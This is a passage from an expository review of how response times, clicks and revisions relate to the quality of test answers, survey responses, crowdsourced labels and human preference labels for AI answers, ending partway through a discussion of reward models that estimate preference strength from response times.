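Once rapid guesses are out of the way, people still differ in how fast they work. The statistician Wim van der Linden proposed a model in 2007 that estimates a person's speed separately from their ability. As Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, describe it, the model has one equation for time and another for accuracy:

log(response time) = λ − τ + random variation

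P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

In the first equation, λ is the item's time intensity, which is higher for items that take longer, and τ is the person's speed. In the second, θ is the person's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

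For example, if a comparison typically takes 60 seconds, a rater with a speed of 0.29 would usually need 45 seconds and one with a speed of −0.29 would usually need 80. If both take 80 seconds, the first has spent almost 1.8 times as long as usual, while the second has worked at their usual pace. A developer who looked only at response times would treat the two answers alike.

Speed and ability can be positively or negatively correlated. In PISA data from 500 Canadian students, Majumdar and Bhaktha estimated a correlation of −0.41, so more able students tended to work more slowly. Holopainen and colleagues assumed positive correlations, between 0.2 and 0.8, in their simulation.

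A developer can apply the first equation to preference data but not the second, because estimating ability requires right answers. Response times alone are enough to estimate each rater's speed and the time each comparison usually takes, as long as different raters judge some of the same pairs. The developer could therefore find labels that took unusually long for a given rater and pair, but would not know whether the extra time improved them.

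Van der Linden's model also assumes that, once a person's speed and ability are known, an unusually slow answer is as likely to be right as a fast one. Data from many tests contradict this.

### When slower answers are better

Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) examined these departures in *The Time on Task Effect in Reading and Problem Solving Is Moderated by Task Difficulty and Skill*. The time-on-task effect is how the chance of a right answer changes as people spend more time on a task. They analysed data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German trial of PIAAC, an international test of adult skills.

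People who took longer on problem-solving tasks were more likely to be right, particularly on harder tasks, but in reading tasks longer times went with more errors, particularly on easier tasks. For more skilled people, the benefit of extra time in problem solving was smaller and the negative effect in reading was stronger.

Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of a task a person can do by routine. Skilled readers understand an easy text almost automatically, so taking a long time suggests that something has gone wrong. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires planning and checking, which take time even when they go well. Raters do both kinds of work, since comparing two short replies to a simple question is mostly routine reading, while checking a long calculation is closer to problem solving. A single rule that rewards either slowness or speed would probably be wrong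 for part of any batch that mixes the two.

*Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (Borchers, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the meaning of a slow response also depends on the student. The study analysed the logs of 794 students at six American schools who had practised algebra with tutoring software. The software checks each step of a solution, such as subtracting 3 from both sides of an equation, and offers hints. The median time between steps was about 20 seconds.

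The researchers estimated each student's response-time propensity, which is how slowly the student typically works after allowing for the skills each step requires. They divided the practice sessions into quarters to measure stability. The propensities from different quarters correlated between 0.51 and 0.64, so students who were slow in one quarter tended to be slow in the others. But most students practised for an hour or less in total, which is too short to show whether the same students would be slow a month later.

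They then compared the propensities with how quickly each student's accuracy improved with practice. Slowness had almost no overall relation to learning, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02. The relation depended on prior proficiency, and the interaction between the two had a coefficient of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). Being one standard deviation slower went with 0.09 standard deviations more learning for a student one standard deviation above average in proficiency, and 0.13 less for a student one standard deviation below.

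Borchers and colleagues suggest that stronger students use the time to explain the steps to themselves, while weaker students are more often stuck or distracted. This explanation is consistent with the logs but unconfirmed, because the software didn't record what students did between steps. The effects are small, and the researchers estimated both proficiency and learning from the same answers, so errors in one estimate may affect the other. The link between slowness and learning was most consistent in the first quarter of a session.

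If the pattern carries over to raters, a long response time would be a better sign from an expert than from a novice. A chemist who spends five minutes on two explanations of a reaction may be checking them, while someone without the background who takes as long may be confused. However, algebra steps involve little reading, and Borchers and colleagues warn that the propensities may work differently when people have more to read.

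### A diffusion model of test answers

Majumdar and Bhaktha tried to explain accuracy and response time through a single process, a variant of the drift-diffusion model. The evidence drifts towards a level that depends on how far the person's ability is above or below the item's difficulty, and the drift slows on average as the evidence nears that level, rather than keeping a constant average speed. The person answers correctly if the evidence reaches the upper threshold first, and incorrectly if it reaches the lower one first.

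Response time can indicate how far a person's ability is from an item's difficulty, but not in which direction. For one PISA mathematics item, the model predicts a 20% chance of full credit for a student whose ability is one unit below the item's difficulty and an 80% chance for a student one unit above it. If both work at the same speed, their predicted median time is 55 seconds. A fast answer can come from someone who sees the solution immediately or from someone who is quickly drawn to a wrong one. A rater can likewise reach a firm preference quickly because they missed an error.

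The model also separates two reasons why an item may take long, which are that students need more evidence before answering or that they accumulate it more slowly. On two of the 12 PISA items, about 70% of students received full credit, but the median times were 38 and 153 seconds. According to the model, students accumulated evidence more slowly on the slower item and needed slightly less of it before answering. A researcher looking only at response times would have concluded that they gathered more evidence on that item.

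In simulations, the amount of evidence that people required before answering had a large effect on how much their answers revealed about their ability. A person whose ability was one unit above an item's difficulty was right 82% of the time with a high threshold for evidence, and 70% of the time with a threshold about half as high. Ten answers from people with the high threshold gave better estimates of ability than 20 answers from people with the low one, so doubling the number of hasty labels may not make up for the haste. The estimates hardly changed when the simulated people reached the same answers in less time, because they still required as much evidence as before.

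The PISA data contradicted one of the model's main predictions. The model predicts that when students' ability is below an item's difficulty, their early answers are right more often than their late ones, because the evidence drifts towards the wrong answer over time. Instead, these students' late answers earned full credit 11.2 percentage points more often than their early ones. The gap was still 6.8 points after the researchers excluded the fastest 20% of responses to each item, which should have removed most rapid guesses.

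One item accounted for much of this gap. Students had to write their own answer, and the researchers counted partial credit as wrong. Among students whose ability was below the item's difficulty, 10.4% of early responses and 35.2% of late ones earned full credit, with median times of 133 and 295 seconds. Late responses may have been more successful partly because a complete answer takes longer to write. Without this item, the gap was 3.3 points, still in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. Van der Linden's model also predicted withheld responses better, mainly because it predicted their times more accurately.

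### Speeding in surveys

Opinion surveys are more like preference labelling than tests are, because most survey questions have no right answer. Researchers therefore can't check whether the fastest respondents score no better than chance, so many compare response times with the time needed to read the question.

Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, or 12 seconds for a 40-word question. Reading 40 words at Brysbaert's average rate takes about 10 seconds, so an average reader who answered immediately afterwards would count as speeding. A threshold of 100 milliseconds per word, or 4 seconds for this question, would flag only people who almost certainly hadn't read it in full.

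The German science test's threshold of 5.6 seconds for about 75 words works out to only about 75 milliseconds per word. A developer who borrows a threshold from survey research could be four times as strict as one who borrows it from educational testing. Neither choice is a mistake in itself. The lower threshold flags people who couldn't have read the question, and the higher one also flags those who read less thoroughly than usual, along with many fast readers.

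Word counts also overstate how much a respondent needs to read. If a survey asks for agreement with ten statements and repeats the same five options each time, people can skip the options after the first statement. A respondent with a settled view on abortion or taxes may also need little time to answer once they recognise the topic.

When survey questions have no right answers, researchers need another sign that speeding lowers the quality of the data. Zhang and Conrad used straightlining, choosing the same option for every statement in a grid, and found that people who speeded were more likely to do it. Straightlining is reasonable evidence of low effort, especially if some of the statements contradict each other, but a person who is equally satisfied with every aspect of a service will also give the same answer throughout.

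### Fast, attentive and slow respondents

Thresholds of this kind divide respondents into those who are too fast and everyone else. Read, Wolters and Berinsky (2022), in *Racing the Clock*, argue that this division misses people who are slow and inattentive. For example, someone who answers a survey while watching television may take a long time on each question without thinking about it.

Their method, response-time attentiveness clustering, starts from the time each respondent spent on each question. It condenses these times into a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between respondents. An algorithm then groups respondents with similar numbers, without any information on who was attentive. Afterwards, the researchers interpret the groups as fast and inattentive, attentive, or slow and inattentive.

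A made-up survey of four questions shows why times on separate questions can reveal more than the total:

| Respondent | 10 words | 60 words | 15 words | 50 words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 s | 19 s | 8 s | 17 s | 50 s |
| Emil | 12 s | 13 s | 12 s | 13 s | 50 s |
| Farah | 3 s | 4 s | 3 s | 4 s | 14 s |
| Greg | 6 s | 20 s | 95 s | 18 s | 139 s |

Dana and Emil took the same total time, but only Dana spent longer on the longer questions, as someone reading them would. Farah answered the two long questions too quickly to have read them. Greg was by far the slowest overall, but his times match Dana's except on the third question. He may have thought hard about that question or been interrupted.

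Read and colleagues validated their groups against other common measures of attentiveness, such as screener questions, which contain an instruction to choose a particular option. Their method requires no additional questions, and respondents don't notice it. Agreement with screeners supports the interpretation of the groups, but a screener is a rough measure because it only shows whether a person read one instruction, which an attentive person can miss.

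The groups also depend on who is in the sample. If most respondents hurry, the algorithm may put many of them into a large middle group that looks normal. A researcher who assumed the middle group was attentive would then be wrong about most of it, unless a screener or other check revealed the mistake.

Slow respondents are the hardest to interpret. Some are distracted, some read slowly or in a second language, and some think carefully about their answers. Distracted respondents may give poor data, while the others may give better data than average. A slow response can also come from an automated program that waits before it answers. If a developer removed all slow raters to exclude the distracted ones, the remaining labels would underrepresent people who need or choose to take more time.

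### Respondents who look answers up

To measure how much people already know about politics, researchers ask survey questions that have right answers, such as who holds a political office or how many seats a party won. In an online survey, no interviewer is watching, so respondents can look up the answers. Marquis (2021), in *Using response times to enhance the reliability of political knowledge items*, studied response times on such questions in a survey after the 2015 Swiss election. A respondent who looks up an answer is likely to take unusually long and to get it right.

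If one person answers from memory in 8 seconds and another looks up the answer online and takes 45, both receive a point. The second person gathered more information while answering, but from outside the questionnaire. A slow right answer here suggests less prior knowledge, although someone who knows a name but is slow to remember it can take just as long.

Developers may want raters to look things up before giving a preference label. A rater who sees two different dates for a treaty can search for the correct one, return after a minute and choose the accurate answer. The search gives the rater strong evidence without increasing their exposure to the two answers. Software that tracks scrolling and gaze within the labelling page would record a one-minute gap, the same as if the rater had taken a break. A browser can detect that the rater switched to another tab, but not whether the rater found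 the date there, and it can't detect a search on a phone.

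## Time, clicks and revisions in labelling work

Companies pay people to label images, videos and short texts so that software can learn from the labels. Many of these tasks, such as deciding whether someone in a video opens a door, have a right answer. Researchers can therefore check whether workers who took longer labelled more accurately, using reference labels from experts or from several people who agree. Most of these studies predate the current practice of comparing AI answers, and their tasks are simpler. A worker can read a tweet in a few seconds, while a pair of AI answers may run to several hundred words.

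### Time and accuracy in video and tweet labelling

Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, asked online workers to tick which household activities took place in short video clips. The 157 possible activities were grouped under 52 questions. A worker who ticked that someone was handling a book, for example, then saw further options such as opening or closing it. In all, 674 workers completed 6,337 tasks.

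The researchers measured quality by recall, the share of a clip's known activities that the worker ticked, and precision, the share of the worker's ticks that were correct. If a clip shows four activities and a worker ticks three, two of them correctly, recall is 50% and precision is 67%.

The time workers spent correlated 0.227 with recall and 0.036 with precision. A linear relation with time therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in recall and 0.1% in precision (the squares of the correlations). Sigurdsson and colleagues considered the trend too weak to use and focused on task design instead.

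Time may have mattered more for recall because a worker who hurries down a long list will miss some activities but can still be right about the ones they tick. If so, time partly reflects how much of the list a worker considered, and is a weaker measure of how much of the video they watched. On average, workers needed 14.1 seconds to watch a clip at double speed and 1.15 seconds to answer each question. With all 52 questions, that comes to about 74 seconds, 60 of them on the questions. A worker who took 20 seconds less could still have watched the entire clip.

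Spending more time on a clip could produce worse labels. When workers answered all the questions after one viewing, recall was 76.7% and the work took 3.8 minutes. When they answered one question per viewing, recall was 66.7% and the work took 7.1 minutes, with almost the same precision. Workers spent much of the additional time rewatching the same clip.

The researchers also recommend combining the ticks of several quick workers. If each worker independently finds half of the activities, two workers together find 75% and three find 88%, because one worker's tick is enough to add an activity to the list. Preference labels don't combine this way, since two raters who missed an error can outvote the one who noticed it.

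In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets*, Zhao, Prosperi and colleagues (2020) found a minimum time below which quality dropped. Workers judged whether tweets reported a job loss, in batches of 12 that each included two control tweets with known answers. The researchers clicked through a batch five times without thinking about the tweets, which took 57 seconds on average. They rejected any batch that a worker completed in under 47 seconds.

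Batches that took less than 90 seconds agreed significantly less with the reference labels, but taking longer than that made no further difference. Ninety seconds is 7.5 seconds per tweet, and clicking alone took about 4.75 seconds. The remaining 2.75 seconds are enough to read about 11 words at Brysbaert's average rate, so a worker who finished faster had probably not read most of the tweets in full.

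The time limit can catch some careless batches that the controls miss, because a worker who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will get both controls right a quarter of the time. But the 90-second figure is approximate. Zhao and colleagues compared everyone below a cut-off with everyone above it, and they derived the reference partly from the workers' consensus, so a careful worker who disagreed with a hasty majority could have counted as wrong.

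### A floor without a slope

A minimum time of this kind can produce a weak correlation even if time makes no difference above it. Suppose that 5% of workers finish in one minute and average 50% accuracy, while the rest take anywhere from two to six minutes and average 80%, however long they take. If accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlation between time and accuracy is about 0.27 across all workers and zero among the slower 95%.

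A developer with such data could improve the labels by removing the one-minute workers, but not by giving more weight to a six-minute worker than to a two-minute worker. Sigurdsson and colleagues similarly report no significant difference in quality among their workers, apart from clear outliers. Like the thresholds for rapid guessing on tests, a minimum time helps identify people who could not have done the task properly, but it can't rank the others.

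Researchers still set minimum times for labelling tasks. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense reasoning about durations, required workers to spend at least five seconds on each task. It also admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% and filtered out unreliable responses. Agreement among the remaining labels reached 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this figure doesn't show how much the five-second minimum contributed because the study also used the other filters.

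A minimum time that suits one task may be useless for another. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, so a rater comparing two 300-word answers could pass a five-second minimum after reading about 20 of the 600 words. The right minimum also depends on how many clicks the task requires. In the tweet study, clicking took more than half of the 90 seconds, whereas a rater can record a preference with one click.

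### Harder items and more practice

Workers may also take longer because an item is hard. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image collections in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. At least 11 people chose a class for each object, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and the researchers collected more votes on ambiguous objects, 11 at a time.

| Image collection | Total time, 11 votes | Time per vote | Total time, 22 votes | Time per vote |
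|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 17.9 s | 1.6 s | 51.4 s | 2.3 s |
| Pascal VOC | 16.5 s | 1.5 s | 49.2 s | 2.2 s |
| KITTI | 18.5 s | 1.7 s | 46.8 s | 2.1 s |
| COCO | 21.1 s | 1.9 s | 53.6 s | 2.4 s |

Objects with 22 votes took 2.5 to 3 times as long in total as objects with 11, mostly because the researchers asked twice as many people. The time per vote, which depends on the workers, rose by 27% to 49%, or roughly half to three-quarters of a second. This smaller increase fits the near-indifference reading, because workers hesitated more over objects that were hard to classify, but it doesn't show that the slower workers were more careful.

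Some items take longer because they require more work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) had workers draw a box around every face in a photograph. Photographs contained up to 14 faces, and workers drew less accurate boxes and missed more faces as the number rose. Since more boxes take longer to draw, slow work can look worse when a developer pools all the photographs.

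The researchers tried five remedies, including payment per face and dividing the work into smaller tasks. Quality improved only when they mixed in photographs with known answers and told workers how well they had done on them. Long AI answers may cause a similar problem, because a rater has more claims to check and more chances to miss an error.

Annotators can also become both faster and more reliable with practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) starts from earlier findings that the time per label falls quickly at the beginning of a session and then levels off, while the labels become more reliable. A developer who gave more weight to slow labels would therefore give the most weight to those from the start of each session, which are the least reliable.

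Räbiger and colleagues therefore used time to describe the tweet instead of the worker. In their data, 44 students had labelled the sentiment of tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. The researchers gave each tweet an ease score, which added up how far the students agreed, how certain a simple prediction program was about the label, and how quickly students typically labelled the tweet:

speed score = 1 − (tweet's median time − shortest median) / (longest median − shortest median)

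If the median times ranged from 4 to 24 seconds, a tweet with a median of 9 seconds would have a speed score of 0.75. The researchers used the median because some students' times had occasional random spikes.

They then divided the tweets into easy and difficult ones. Programs that learned from easy tweets predicted sentiment up to 6% better than programs that learned from difficult ones, provided the students had already had some practice. But the ease score also includes agreement and certainty, so the result doesn't show whether time alone could identify the reliable labels. If several raters judged each pair of AI answers, a developer could calculate a typical time for each pair in the same way, but would need to allow for the length of the answers.

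### Logs from people who evaluate AI output

Preference labels usually have no correct answer to check against, so de Langis and colleagues compared raters with each other in their study of blurred AI answers. Agreement is a weak substitute for correctness because raters can make the same mistake. In this study, the three raters for each pair of answers reached an agreement score of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time.

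Raters who agreed behaved only slightly differently from those who disagreed. They moved between the prompt and the two answers 2.42 times on average, compared with 2.56 for those who disagreed. Raters who agreed also focused on slightly more of the same words, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who repeatedly reread, because they may be unsure, and labels from abnormally fast reading, because they may be poor. In their data, however, rereading was associated with agreement, so switching back and forth between the two answers would be a better warning sign. Even then, a disputed label may reflect a real difference in taste.

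Suggestions from an AI model can save time and increase agreement without improving the labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people first checked an AI model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they later assigned labels without seeing the model's, they took about 50% longer and agreed slightly less.

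This evidence is weak because it comes from only two people, and it doesn't show that the slower labels were worse. People who see a suggestion may accept it when they are unsure, so their agreement with the model, and with each other, partly reflects the suggestion. Penquitt and colleagues measured this effect by collecting some votes without a proposed class. Before correction, showing workers a proposed class raised that class's share of the votes by 7 percentage points in Pascal VOC and by 17 points for kitchen objects in COCO, but not in KITTI. A quick vote may therefore mean that the object was obvious or that the worker accepted the proposal without much thought.

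Raters may be less attentive when they have more to read. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), an evaluation of AI-written summaries, included an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed, even though the study screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. Someone who failed the check may still have read some of the material, but the low pass rate is a reason not to use the average rater as a standard.

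Judging whether an AI answer is correct is a better test of response time than choosing a preferred answer, because the judgment can be right or wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gave people this task and recorded the time and outcome of each judgment, their confidence, and how long they took to rate that confidence. The software also recorded whether it had submitted the answer automatically when time ran out. Without this record, a long response time from someone who had left the desk would look like careful deliberation.

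Researchers can use such data to check whether slower judgments of the same AI answer are more often correct. The result might not apply to preferences, since a rater can correctly judge that two answers are both accurate and then choose between them on style.

### Turning clicks and pauses into predictions

Two people can spend the same time on a task but work very differently. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) proposed using the whole record of what a worker does on the page. They illustrate the idea with two workers who add descriptive tags to an image. The diligent worker pauses before typing the first tag, scrolls, pauses again and then types the second. The lazy worker types both tags without a break and waits before submitting. The lazy worker's pause lasts 5.3 seconds, while the diligent worker's pauses total 2.9 seconds, so in this example when the pauses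 occur matters more than how long they last.

A script on the page collects such records by logging every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and switch to another window, along with the time. The software merges an unbroken run of scrolling into one event and records the total distance, so that a worker can't appear busy just by scrolling up and down. It adds a delay event for every 200 milliseconds without activity.

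The software then condenses the events into numerical features, such as the total time, the time before typing begins, the distance scrolled and the number of different characters typed. A prediction program learns how these features relate to quality in submissions that the researchers have already scored, then predicts the quality of the rest. Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested this on three tasks.

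| Task | Data | Prediction | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 submissions, 21 workers | Whether at least 80% of words were right | 83% accurate | 63% if the program always predicts a pass |
| Tagging four images | 114 submissions, 52 workers | Whether the worker cheated | 93% accurate | 85% if the program always predicts no cheating |
| Reading a passage and answering nine questions | 63 submissions, 45 workers | Number of right answers | Correlation of 0.26 | Correlation of 0 if the log contains no information |

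In the first two tasks, the log contained part of the worker's answer. Workers marked nouns by clicking on them, so a worker who hardly clicked had missed most of the nouns. When the researchers removed the click features, accuracy fell to 78%. In the tagging task, the program relied on the total time and the number of different characters typed, and that number also depends on the tags themselves. When a rater chooses between two AI answers with one click, the log contains no comparable information.

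The prediction was weakest on the reading task, which is the closest to comparing AI answers. The correlation there was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The program relied mainly on time on the page, mouse movement, scrolling and clicks. Rzeszotarski and Kittur suggest that movement and scrolling may reflect how often workers returned to the passage while answering.

Stable differences between people explained much more of the variation in scores than the logged behaviour did. In the noun task, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.33 when the program used behaviour alone and at 0.89 when it was also given each worker's identity. Since the 21 workers often submitted several times, the program may also have learned to recognise individual habits, such as a particular way of scrolling, which could make it less accurate for new workers.

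The researchers also tested whether a program trained on one task could predict scores on another. A program trained only on the reading task predicted scores in the noun task with a correlation of 0.49. Oddly, this is higher than its correlation on the reading task, and higher than the 0.33 from the program trained on the noun task. With only 21 workers, a few people who submitted many times could have produced this result, so it is weak evidence that such programs work on new tasks.

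### Predictions for new workers and new objects

In a larger test, described in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) recorded 106 workers making 3,984 judgments of whether a web page was relevant to a search topic, and compared the labels with experts' judgments. About two-thirds of the labels were right, so a program that always predicted "right" would have been accurate 65.6% of the time.

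The researchers' approach reached 70.3%. A version that used behaviour alone, by counting short sequences of events such as two clicks followed by a scroll, reached 68.4%. A program that used the workers' past accuracy but not their behaviour reached 69.6%, so a developer who already knows how accurate workers have been may gain little from a log of their behaviour.

A log may be more useful for new workers, who have no record. When Goyal and colleagues tested workers who were not in the training data, the always-right prediction was again accurate 65.6% of the time. A program using total times, pauses and event counts reached 67.9%, while a simpler program with the same kinds of features reached only 60.4%. The researchers still cut labelling costs by 9%, without reducing quality, by using predicted quality to decide how many labels each page needed.

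Much better predictions are possible when the work consists of mouse movements. Heim, Seitel and colleagues (2016), in *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence*, asked workers to trace the outline of a car or a cat in a photograph. They scored each outline by how well the area inside it overlapped with a reference:

overlap score = 2 × shared area / (worker's area + reference area)

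If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8. The features included mouse speed, the number of corrections and how closely the outline followed edges in the photograph. In a test on cars, the program accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, even with workers and photographs that were new to it.

This success probably depends on the task. Tracing a cat's ear carefully requires moving the mouse slowly along it, but someone can read an AI answer carefully without moving the mouse at all. Two of the most useful features were how closely the outline followed edges and how far the mouse travelled relative to the outline's length. Six or seven well-chosen features predicted about as well as the full set of 53.

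The program could also score outlines of kinds of objects it had not been trained on, with larger errors for less similar ones. When it learned from animals and then scored outlines of vehicles, or the reverse, its typical error stayed below 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Workers were still tracing outlines, however, so this is a much smaller change than applying the program to people who compare essays.

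About 2% of the outlines were poor but received a high predicted score. For cars, the most common reason was that the worker had misunderstood which object to trace and had put effort into accurately tracing the wrong one, such as a truck. Similarly, a rater asked which of two answers is more accurate may read both carefully but choose the friendlier one.

### Quality and exposure

A program that predicts whether a label is right does not measure how much the rater looked at. Suppose an expert reads 100 words of a 600-word pair of answers and is right 90% of the time, while a beginner reads all 600 and is right 70% of the time. A program trained to predict right answers will learn to score the expert's behaviour higher. A developer who took that score as a measure of how much each rater read would wrongly conclude that the expert had read more.

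The same log shows whether the last paragraph ever appeared on the screen, which is more direct evidence of exposure and requires no prediction. To check whether the rater read it, the developer could ask a question about its content. De Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, which raters in their study often skipped. Such questions also encourage people to finish reading.

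A program that predicts the quality of preference labels from raters' behaviour needs examples of good and bad labels to learn from. Developers can use agreement with other raters to decide which labels are good, but if 70% of raters prefer short answers, the program will learn to treat the behaviour of people who prefer long ones, such as scrolling to the end before choosing, as a sign of a bad label.

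### What a revision records

A count of revisions can include changes of mind, edits to a text and corrections of slips. These events may look alike in a log, as four imaginary raters show:

| What the rater does | Recorded revisions | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks B, then A half a second later | 1 changed answer | The first click was a slip |
| Clicks B, opens the rest of answer A, reads for 40 seconds and clicks A | 1 changed answer | New evidence |
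| Clicks B, waits 40 seconds on the same screen and clicks A | 1 changed answer | Further thought, doubt or an interruption |
| Clicks A once and rewrites the written reason three times | 3 text edits | The wording, or uncertainty about the choice |

Only the second rater certainly saw more material between the two clicks. A developer could identify some slips by the half-second gap between clicks, and some changes based on new material by the scrolling between clicks. The total number of revisions doesn't distinguish slips from changes based on new material.

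On a test, an answer key shows whether a change helped. But the number of changes can still be misleading, because students who are unsure of more answers have more reason to change them. Suppose a weaker student starts with 10 of 20 answers right, changes six and finishes with 13 right. A stronger student starts with 18 right, changes one and finishes with 19. The student who made more changes has the lower score, although changing answers helped both students. Preference labels have no answer key to show whether a switch from B to A was an improvement.

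Editing text adds another difficulty, because time, keystrokes and mental effort can diverge. A translator correcting a machine translation may spend two minutes checking a legal term and then change one word, but retype a clumsy sentence in 20 seconds without thinking about its meaning. The first correction probably takes more thought, even though it takes far fewer keystrokes. If the translator checks a difficult sentence and finds it correct, the log shows no edits at all.

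When a worker leaves a label unchanged, they may have checked it and found it accurate, or they may have hardly looked. Penquitt and colleagues asked a second worker to review a box that someone had already drawn around an object, and to accept or correct it. The recorded times don't distinguish drawing a new box from correcting or accepting an existing one, so they don't show how long workers spent on the boxes they accepted.

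Some labelling logs include a measure of revision, but it was not among the strongest predictors of quality. Rzeszotarski and Kittur counted backspace presses but single out other features as predictive, such as total time and the number of different characters. Heim and colleagues expected reliable workers to spend more effort on adjustments. They counted a mouse movement as a correction if it began at a point the worker had already used, unless it continued the previous line. The number of corrections did not stand out in their analysis, although the distance the mouse travelled may have captured some of the same effort.

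The software that de Langis and colleagues used didn't let raters return to a pair once they had moved on, so their data can't be used to test whether reconsidered preferences are better. In 1.9% of trials, the rater had read less than 10% of the words. The researchers suspect that some of these raters had moved on by accident, but accidents are harder to tell from carelessness when raters can't go back and correct them.

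A developer could test whether revisions are informative in preference labelling by recording each answer a rater selects and what the rater reads between selections, then showing the same pairs to the same raters some weeks later. If raters repeated their final choice less often after changing their mind than after choosing once, revisions would be a sign of uncertainty. The comparison would have to use pairs of similar difficulty, since pairs of answers close in quality probably lead to both more revisions and less stable choices.

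## Reward models trained with response times

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not how much better the rater found it. Several research groups have tried to estimate the strength of the preference from response times, assuming that a faster choice reflects a stronger preference.

Knowing the strength of preferences can improve an AI system's decisions. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally disastrous. The right choice depends on how strongly people prefer good results to mediocre ones and mediocre results to disasters, not just on the order in which they rank them. Preference strength also helps a reward model infer preferences between answers that nobody compared. If raters strongly prefer answer A to answer C but only slightly prefer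 A to B, they would probably prefer B to C.

Developers can ask raters directly how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could rate one answer "slightly better" or "much better" than another. When some of them judged the same pairs again, their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" labels. But unlike response times, these ratings of strength take raters extra effort.

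### Estimating preference strength from choices and times

The basic method comes from the drift-diffusion model. Here the drift μ stands for the rater's preference strength. It is positive if the rater prefers A, negative if the rater prefers B, and zero if the rater is indifferent. With noise of size 1, the running total of evidence at time t is

X(t) = μt + W(t)

The rater chooses A when the total reaches a, and B when it reaches −a. If we write a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the total at the moment of choice equals a times the choice. The noise averages out to zero at that moment, so the average total also equals μ times the mean time. Therefore

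a × mean choice = μ × mean time

mean choice / mean time = μ/a

Choices that are both consistent and fast indicate a strong preference. The chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2aμ)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2aμ. The mean choice is therefore tanh(aμ), which rises from −1 to 1 as aμ increases and flattens at both ends. The mean time is (a/μ)tanh(aμ).

In the table, a is 1. The last column gives the number of untimed labels a developer would need to estimate μ as precisely as with one timed label, when each pair has many labels.

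| Preference strength μ | Share choosing A | Mean time | Untimed labels per timed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous. As μ goes from 2 to 3, the share choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, while the mean response time falls by almost a third. If an indifferent rater takes a minute on average, the mean falls from 29 seconds to 20.

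If 100 raters judge a pair, all of them choose A 16% of the time when μ is 2 and 78% of the time when μ is 3, so a unanimous result is little evidence of which value is correct. The mean response times would normally distinguish the two values, because their standard errors are only about 0.03 and 0.02. When raters are split evenly on a pair, response times add almost nothing to the estimate of μ.

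This advantage matters more for teaching the reward model to score other answers than for finding out which answer in a pair is better, since 100 unanimous raters have already settled that.

### From one pair to many

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended this estimate to many pairs at once. They assume that a person's liking for an option is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and quality. For each pair, they divide the mean choice by the mean time, and then they fit the weights by ordinary linear regression. They illustrate the benefit with an online shop whose customers skip most recommended products. The skips look the same in a record of choices, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

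The researchers put the method into a program that has a limited amount of the person's time to use. It picks pairs of options to show, estimates the person's tastes from the answers and drops the least promising options until one remains. Asking mainly about near-ties could provide more information from choices alone, but people take longest over those pairs, and the program can't identify them in advance.

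In simulations based on three sets of human data, the program found the best option more often when it used response times. Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant's choices and response times, then used the fitted model to generate the answers for these simulations, so the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes. The researchers warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where participants' attention varies.

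Li and colleagues' method needs averages over repeated answers to the same pair, but in preference data a pair often has only one label. Dividing a single choice by its response time gives erratic estimates. If μ is 2, for example, a rater can happen to answer after 0.1 units of time, which would give an estimate of 10.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid this division by training on a loss, a penalty that the training tries to make as small as possible. If g is the model's current estimate of μ/a for a pair, the loss for one label is

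½ × time × g² − choice × g

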